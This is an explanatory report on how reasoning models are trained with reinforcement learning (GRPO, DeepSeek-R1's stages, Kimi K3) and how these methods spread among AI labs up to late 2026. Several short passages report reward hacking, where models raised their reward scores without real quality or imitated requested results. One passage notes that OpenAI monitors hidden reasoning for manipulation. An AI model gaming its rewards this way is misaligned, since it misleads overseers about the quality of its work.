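# How training methods for reasoning models spread, and what that does to the lead of frontier AI labs

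## Reasoning models and the method that trains them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released one, o1, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, and labs in several countries reproduced and improved it within weeks or months. The spread of such methods affects how long the frontier labs, the companies with the most capable models, can stay ahead. Researchers express that lead as a capability gap, the number of months between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it.

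### From base model to reasoning model

Building a language model starts with pre-training. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has had little training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek's reasoning models, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper.

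Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

For chat models the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's rankings of answers. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that DeepSeek replaced the reward model with a program that checks each answer and returns right or wrong. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, had already named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with a reference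 answer, and runs code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that programs can also check formal proofs, database lookups and games.

Many tasks are not on that list. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they had no easy way to tell whether a proof was correct. Essays have no reference answer to check against. The team also had a reason not to use a reward model instead. When they trained against one that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while results on programming-contest problems fell. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit, but it can still happen, since code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

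RLVR rewards the model for a correct final answer but doesn't show it how to reason. DeepSeek also rewarded its model for putting the working and the answer in the right places in its output. Across many attempts at a hard problem, those that happen to go step by step, check a result or abandon a bad approach reach the right answer more often. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers, so it does these things more often and its responses get longer.

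DeepSeek's clearest demonstration is R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often in its working as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Some of the growth depended on DeepSeek's decision at step 8,200 to double the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

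Part of the success is due to the base model. DeepSeek's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and strengthen. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, a newsletter article from the day after R1's release, says that this training needs a very strong base model, and that nobody knows exactly which traits make a base model suitable.

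Models with about the same pre-training loss can differ in capability because of what happens after pre-training. This loss measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text, and it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of that article, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at about the same loss but gives them scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. These differences reflect everything that happened after pre-training, including the longer reasoning some models do when used, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

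Progress across the whole field loosely fits the same picture. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it began five months before o1 came out.

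### One training step of GRPO

RLVR determines where the reward comes from, and a separate algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's parameters. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a less resource-intensive variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

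Both algorithms compare an answer's reward with an expected reward. PPO gets the expected reward from a value model, an extra network that is usually about as large as the model in training and therefore takes a lot of memory and computation. Accurate predictions are also difficult, because the value model must predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be right, and in a long chain of reasoning the second half may overturn the first. GRPO has no value model. It has the model in training answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of those answers as the expected reward.

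A step begins with a question, to which the model generates a group of $G$ answers. A program checks each answer and assigns it a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Suppose the model gives 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are right. A single right answer among 8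 would have an advantage of about +2.65, while 7 right answers would have only about +0.38 each.

If all 8 answers are right, or all 8 wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common. A model that solves a question one time in twenty has a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) of failing all 8 attempts, and a 44% chance of failing all 16 if it makes 16. That is one reason to use large groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives another reason, which is that GRPO values an answer only relative to the others in its group, so developers often sample far more answers per question than they would with PPO. Shao and colleagues sampled 64, and DeepSeek later used 16 much longer ones for R1-Zero. Later methods discard the uniform groups, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this biases training towards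 problems of middling difficulty. Discarding groups also doesn't help with questions that the base model can never solve.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes useless steps, training reinforces those steps too. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) lists this among the method's main weaknesses.

The last part of the step changes the parameters, written $\theta$, to increase this quantity:

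$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model now assigns to answer $o_i$ to question $q$, and $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the model as it stood when it generated the group. The ratio $\rho_i$ therefore starts at 1 and shows how far the update has moved the probability of that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over questions and groups. (Shao and colleagues compute the ratio for each token and average over the answer; the formula above, from *DeepSeek-R1*, treats the answer as a unit.)

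Clipping stops a handful of samples from changing the model too much at once. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the update has already made a right answer from the example, which has an advantage of 1.73, 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped product is 2.60 and the clipped one is 2.08. The formula takes the smaller value, which stays at 2.08 if the answer becomes even more likely, so raising its probability further gains nothing. For a wrong answer, lowering the probability gains nothing further once it has fallen to 0.8 times its original value. The final term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

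Someone who has only the formula still has to choose the settings, and the values that work can be surprising. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, fifty times the usual value, because a low setting cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt the model. It set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. These settings are part of what developers call the training recipe, which also includes the algorithm, reward design, data preparation and order of stages, but not the model's weights or the chips it runs on.

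GRPO itself is probably not the most important part of the method. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of maths problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. *Tulu 3* used PPO for RLVR, and Raschka cites another team that got better reasoning and longer answers from plain PPO with a right-or-wrong reward. According to Interconnects, the reward and the data are key, and many of the smaller details are interchangeable. GRPO is appealing because it is simple and saves memory, and it remains a baseline for newer work such as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026).

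### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its training had also covered little beyond problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, in four stages.

DeepSeek began with the cold start. It collected several thousand examples of long reasoning, most of them from R1-Zero, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples.

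DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several answers to each question and keeping only the good ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model, rather than the model it had just trained, on all 800,000 examples, so R1 acquired the gains from the earlier reinforcement learning by training on text.

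Training ended with a second round of reinforcement learning, which mixed checkable problems with general requests. Reward models scored the responses to the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The round used these preference scores only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Model | Maths (AIME 2024, %) | Following instructions (IF-Eval, %) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0, % won) | Programming contests (Codeforces rating) |
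|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no cold start | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1444 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1534 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1687 |
| After rejection sampling and fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1746 |
| R1, after final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2029 |

The four training stages made R1 almost no better at mathematics than R1-Zero, and on CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition, R1-Zero scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. The cold start initially made the model worse. The longer pipeline did make R1 a usable assistant and much better at programming. If the base model is good enough, R1-Zero's shorter recipe can produce most of the reasoning ability.

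### What can spread

Five things can pass from one lab to another, often separately: the knowledge that the approach works, the algorithm, the data and training environments, the software, and the weights or outputs of a finished model.

OpenAI revealed little more to its rivals with o1 than that the approach works. That is useful to know, because a lab that knows a goal is within reach can commit people and chips to it. After R1's release, Interconnects went further and argued that new technical recipes "normally aren't moats", because a proof of concept or a leak spreads the knowledge. R1 is a striking example of this, but it is only one case.

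The GRPO algorithm is a few lines of mathematics that anyone can copy from a paper, and it had been public for seven months when o1 appeared. Yet research on reasoning models had no clear founding paper, according to Interconnects, until DeepSeek's report on R1. This suggests that a published algorithm has little effect until somebody shows what it can do at scale.

Data and training environments take more labour. A training environment is a set of tasks and the program that presents them and checks the results. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Building the checks also takes work. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests, and had a language model write programs to generate tests for them. It threw out tests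 that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught faulty solutions.

The software has to switch continually between generating answers, checking them and updating the model, while fitting several large networks into the same memory. DeepSeek divided its system into four modules and ran the slow checking programs while other work went on. Its January 2025 report included neither the data nor a proper account of this infrastructure, according to Interconnects. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025), a project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, released both for its own version of the method. The training code is built on an open framework named verl, and the data is a set of 17,000 maths questions.

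A finished model can spread as weights or as outputs. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and its licence lets others train models on its outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on its 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. A developer who distils gets some of the other model's ability without having to master the method that produced it. Distillation can also replace part of the method. Interconnects expected most later groups to skip the R1-Zero step and take their cold-start examples from R1.

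### Compute and the stake of chip policy

All of these routes still require compute, which is the amount of calculation a task takes. Compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Large training runs in 2026 take on the order of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles a lab's effective compute without adding chips.

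Export controls on chips and legal duties tied to training compute address only the amount of hardware and computation, but when a training method spreads, every follower can do more with the chips it already has. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) discussed Anthropic's statement that its frontier models had for the most part needed no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. backslashN worried about plans that rely on inspectors to watch every large cluster of chips and so let methods circulate freely. Such plans fail once a cluster small enough to escape inspection can train a dangerous model.

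## How the method spread, from OpenAI's o1 to late 2026

### What OpenAI showed and withheld

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's article from the same day, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught it to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. Two plots in the article show o1's accuracy on AIME problems rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to think about each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

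Rivals could learn from the article that reinforcement learning was the main part of the method and that it kept improving results as OpenAI added compute. The article leaves out the algorithm, the reward, the training problems and the base model.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought. The article contains several examples from o1-preview, but users saw only a summary that the model wrote. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its users. It argued that the model had to think freely for this to work, without training on company policy, and that the resulting reasoning might be unfit to show. It also listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival could have fine-tuned its own model on the raw reasoning.

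### Between o1 and R1

Much of what DeepSeek later used was already public. DeepSeek had posted its GRPO paper on 5 February 2024, 220 days before o1. The Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 3, with data and code, on 21 November 2024. Tulu 3's training used RLVR only briefly, though. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on Tulu 3, its reinforcement learning ran for hundreds of update steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero.

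Many outside researchers instead suspected that o1 searched through a tree of partial solutions while a second model graded each step. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released in November 2024, combined fine-tuning with a similar search. In October 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University began publishing a diary of its attempts to replicate o1. By the second instalment, in November, the group had turned to fine-tuning on o1's outputs.

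Two Chinese companies then introduced models that, like o1, reasoned at length. DeepSeek made R1-Lite-Preview available on its chat site on 20 November, 69 days after o1, and let users read the raw reasoning. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. Neither company explained how it had trained its model, but R1-Lite-Preview suggests that DeepSeek had a working method two months before it published one.

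### R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, and published R1's weights and a report on its training. On the same day Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, presented Kimi k1.5 and published a report on its training but not its weights.

Both labs rewarded correct final answers, sampled several answers to each question and measured each against the group's average. Neither used a value model or tree search. They could not have copied each other's reports, so they must have arrived at the method independently or drawn on the same sources, such as OpenAI's article and the earlier literature. Either way, a capable lab that knew o1 existed could apparently find the method within a few months.

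DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and models that grade individual steps, without success, and had given up on both. This was useful to anyone still pursuing those ideas. According to Interconnects, researchers trying to replicate o1 had already been moving away from explicit search.

R1 was also far cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged \$2.19 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged \$60 for o1.

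### Replications in days, weeks and months

The first replications were small demonstrations. On 24 January, four days after R1, a group at the University of California, Berkeley released TinyZero. TinyZero trained models of up to a few billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to try combinations and check them. A day later, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published SimpleRL, which used PPO instead of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 8,000 problems. The HKUST group had probably been testing the idea already, because five days is very little time to set up, run and write up such an experiment.

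Larger open projects followed within weeks. On 28 January, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, announced Open-R1, a public effort to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's pipeline, starting with the data. On 10 February, another Berkeley group released DeepScaleR, which took the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it further with reinforcement learning, raising the maximum answer length in stages. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, came out on 18 February. Like R1-Zero, it started from a base model, but it used plain PPO and dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

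Companies took a few months to publish results from larger training runs. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, appeared in March. One of its changes to GRPO, called clip-higher, raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged. The usual limit is 1.2 times the old probability, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, and unusual words that might lead to a better line of reasoning gain very little. DAPO raised the limit to 1.28.

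That month, LG AI Research in South Korea released EXAONE Deep, which it trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April. Its four-stage training pipeline was much like R1's, and the main round of reasoning training used only 3,995 problems. In May, Nvidia published its report on Llama-Nemotron, a family that it built on Meta's open-weight Llama models and trained partly on R1's outputs.

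In June the French company Mistral released Magistral, which it trained without using reasoning generated by other models. Mistral used a version of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, and no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Six days later the Shanghai company MiniMax released MiniMax-M1. In September a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on one of Alibaba's base models.

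### The closed labs

Google was the first of OpenAI's large American rivals to release a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024. That was a month before DeepSeek released R1, so Google cannot have learned the method from DeepSeek's report. xAI followed with Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. All three companies described their training only in general terms.

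Meta was much slower. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 were not reasoning models. In September 2025, a research group at the company published CWM, an open-weight reasoning model for code, and described how it was trained. Meta released its first flagship reasoning model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its training method private.

Release dates show only the latest time by which a lab must have had the method. Epoch AI's newsletter article *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports hearsay that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 165 days after the announcement. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer than one counted from the announcement.

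### Methods that crossed between China and the United States

The algorithm in MiniMax-M1 changes GRPO's clipping, under which a token in a right answer stops contributing once its ratio passes 1.2. MiniMax found that this often affected words such as "However" and "Wait". They are rare in a base model's output, so their probabilities soon rise by large factors, yet they often mark the points where the model reconsiders. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps every token in the update and caps only its weight:

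$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\ c)\big)\; A \,\log \pi_\theta(o_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ and $A$ are the ratio and the advantage, as in GRPO, and $c$ is the cap. The symbol sg means that the optimizer treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. Training can therefore keep changing the token's probability, which appears in the last factor, however high the ratio goes.

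In October 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities published ScaleRL, a large comparison of reinforcement learning methods. For their recommended recipe, they chose CISPO as the loss function and adopted MiniMax's practice of computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

Other American developers borrowed from Chinese labs too. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and recorded which of 13 popular methods each report mentions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used masked importance sampling, which China's Ant Group had introduced with its Ring-1T model. This method leaves out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. The American company Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air,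 a base model from China's Zhipu, and published its own complete training recipe in the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*.

Chinese labs had also built on American work, including o1 and PPO, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017. They learned from each other too. Pan found that MiniMax-M1 used three of DAPO's techniques, and that MiniMax tried clip-higher but did not keep it. The food-delivery company Meituan used Alibaba's GSPO algorithm in a later version of its LongCat model. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token.

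OpenAI published much less. It released the weights of its gpt-oss reasoning models in August 2025, but Pan found no detail in the models' report about which of these methods, if any, OpenAI had used.

### What Moonshot disclosed with Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot's reports show how far the published methods had moved beyond maths problems by 2026. *Kimi K2* (2025) had already described a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model acts in real and simulated environments. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), its successor K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), followed on 2 February and gives the full training objective:

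$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{|y_j|}\Big(\text{Clip}(\rho_{j,i},\,\alpha,\,\beta)\,(r_j - \bar r) - \tau\,(\log \rho_{j,i})^2\Big)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers the model writes to a question, $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $N$ is the total number of tokens in the batch. Unlike GRPO, this objective does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, compared with about +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. If only 1 is right, it gets +0.875, compared with about +2.65 under GRPO. Kimi's objective therefore gives much less extra weight to rare successes. The term with $\tau$ discourages large changes in any token's probability.

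Moonshot also clips differently. GRPO clips a token only when its probability has moved far in the direction the reward pushes it. Moonshot ignores every token whose ratio falls outside the range set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whether the answer was right or wrong. Like Ant's method, this limits the damage when the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same token. Moonshot found it essential for stable training on long tasks that involve tools.

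K2.5 also learned to direct other copies of a model. Moonshot trained an orchestrator, which divides a task among subagents, while keeping the subagents fixed. This avoided having to assign credit among the subagents, which is difficult because a correct final result does not prove that each one did its part well. Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would have encouraged it to create subagents pointlessly, so Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the overall result.

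To control the length of the reasoning, Moonshot alternated between training with a token budget and training without one. When there was a budget, answers that exceeded it earned no reward, but only if the model already solved that problem often enough. Training without a budget kept the model from losing the ability to use longer reasoning on hard problems. This method cut the output of the earlier K2 Thinking by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

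Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026). In its launch post (Kimi, 2026), it promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it did. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models Moonshot tested.

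*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot used reinforcement learning to produce nine separate models for K3, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and coding tasks) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot set the effort level with a token budget and gave a reward of −1 to any answer that went over it.

Moonshot then merged the nine specialists into a single model. This model generated its own answers and received a reward for each token based on how likely the matching specialist would have been to write that token. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the model learned from its own attempts, and Moonshot could reuse its existing reinforcement learning system.

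Much of the K3 report describes the infrastructure for training on long tasks. Each attempt ran its commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes during training and evaluation. Because some attempts took far longer than others, the system paused the unfinished ones once enough had finished, then resumed them in the next round. Moonshot also designed the rewards assuming the model would cheat, so a web project received no reward if it failed to build or only imitated the requested result.

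Along with the weights, Moonshot released the sandbox software and several other parts of its infrastructure. In *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release, Diogenes / Oratis counted six code repositories under permissive licences, though the weights have a more restrictive one. The sandbox repository contains no reinforcement learning code. Anyone who wants to repeat K3's training would still have to write that code and assemble the tasks.

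K3 also drew on DeepSeek's work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed attention memory to DeepSeek-V2 and its method for balancing work among the model's parts to DeepSeek-V3.

Moonshot disclosed less about its next model, K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the 24 October announcement as a launch post, not a technical report. The post attributes the model's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot had released the weights by 5 November, when TechNode reported the release in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

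By then many Chinese companies could build such models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but Pan's sample includes two Meituan reasoning models from before then.

### Dates and lags

The table counts days from the releases of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Events before a release have negative numbers.

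| Date | Event | Lab and country | What became public | Days since o1 | Days since R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Feb 2024 | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek, China | GRPO algorithm, weights | −220 | −350 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI, US | Access to the model, outline of the approach | 0 | −130 |
| 20 Nov 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek, China | Access to the model, raw reasoning | 69 | −61 |
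| 21 Nov 2024 | Tulu 3 | Allen Institute for AI, US | Weights, data, code, report | 70 | −60 |
| 28 Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba, China | Weights | 77 | −53 |
| 19 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google, US | Access to the model | 98 | −32 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek, China | Weights, report | 130 | 0 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot, China | Access to the model, report | 130 | 0 |
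| 24 Jan 2025 | TinyZero | UC Berkeley, US | Code | 134 | 4 |
| 25 Jan 2025 | SimpleRL | HKUST, Hong Kong | Code, data, write-up | 135 | 5 |
| 28 Jan 2025 | Open-R1 announced | Hugging Face, US and France | Plan; code and data followed | 138 | 8 |
| 10 Feb 2025 | DeepScaleR | UC Berkeley, US | Weights, data, code | 151 | 21 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI, US | Access to the model | 158 | 28 |
| 18 Feb 2025 | Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun and Tsinghua, China | Weights, data, code | 159 | 29 |
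| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | Access to the model | 165 | 35 |
| 18 Mar 2025 | DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua, China | Data, code, report | 187 | 57 |
| 18 Mar 2025 | EXAONE Deep | LG, South Korea | Weights, report | 187 | 57 |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba, China | Weights; report followed in May | 229 | 99 |
| 2 May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron report | Nvidia, US | Weights, data, report | 232 | 102 |
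| 10 Jun 2025 | Magistral | Mistral, France | Report, weights of the smaller model | 271 | 141 |
| 16 Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax, China | Weights, report | 277 | 147 |
| 9 Sep 2025 | K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42, UAE | Weights, report | 362 | 232 |
| 15 Oct 2025 | ScaleRL | Meta and universities, US and UK | Report | 398 | 268 |
| 2 Feb 2026 | Kimi K2.5 report | Moonshot, China | Weights, report | 508 | 378 |
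| 8 Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta, US | Access to the model | 573 | 443 |
| 27 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 report | Moonshot, China | Weights, report, infrastructure code | 683 | 553 |

The table lists only published work, so it leaves out labs that had the method but didn't publish it. The projects also differ greatly in size. TinyZero took four days and Magistral took 141 days, but Mistral was training a commercial model.

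### The channels

Most of the traceable detail about these methods spread through papers. A lab that reads about a method still has to implement it, and code libraries save smaller developers much of that work. Pan followed seven open-source libraries for reinforcement learning, including ByteDance's verl and Nvidia's NeMo-RL. Once a library includes a method, users can often turn it on by changing one setting.

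Libraries adopted popular methods quickly. One library had clip-higher a day after the DAPO paper, and one had GSPO three days after its publication. Four more added GSPO within a week of publication, and all seven libraries have it now. Among the recent methods that Pan could date exactly, the median delay was 30 days. CISPO may have taken longer, up to 135 days. One library, TRL, added it in a commit named after a large comparison study, apparently ScaleRL.

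Of 1,598 papers between January 2025 and June 2026 that proposed a general training method, only 37 had their method added to any of the seven libraries. Libraries rarely rejected the others in public, and for the great majority Pan found no public proposal to add them. The 37 papers were more likely than the rest to have tested their method on models with at least 30 billion parameters, and more likely to have made a small change to the existing formula. Methods do not seem to be added mainly by employees of the company behind a library. For 18 of the 37, someone who was not an author of the paper added the method to at least one library that the authors' own company did not maintain.

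The largest developers depend less on these libraries. Only 4 of the 13 model reports in Pan's sample name one of the seven libraries as their training system, and most of the others name in-house software. These labs probably take ideas from papers and write their own code. Smaller developers can use the libraries directly. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from the South Korean company Motif Technologies, describes connecting the company's model to NeMo-RL and training it with the library's existing GRPO code.

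People carry knowledge that never appears in a paper. Epoch AI mentions gossip between researchers and moves from labs with a lot of compute to labs with less, such as from OpenAI to Mistral. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist that December. Researchers also move from smaller labs to larger ones. It is hard to tell how much any of these moves sped up a particular model, because neither employer publishes what a new hire brought.

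Knowledge that something is possible also spreads, and Epoch AI compares its effect on other labs to that of the first four-minute mile. For reasoning models, this effect may have started before o1 came out, because Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry.

### How this compares with GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a good test of how much other teams can reproduce from limited information. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, an academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. The team had known some high-level features of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques. Epoch AI calls RoseTTAFold close to a reproduction after seven months, although it scored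 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

GPT-3 spread more slowly, even though OpenAI had described it in a detailed paper in May 2020. The South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model of similar size, a year later. In May 2022, about 23 months after the paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication that researchers could download. Ben Cottier concluded in a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that the biggest obstacle had been getting enough compute.

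Some of the GPT-3 lag also came from labs not announcing the models they had. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. A strong rival therefore first had a comparable model about seven months after GPT-3. For o1, that lag was at most 98 days, the time Google took to release its first reasoning model.

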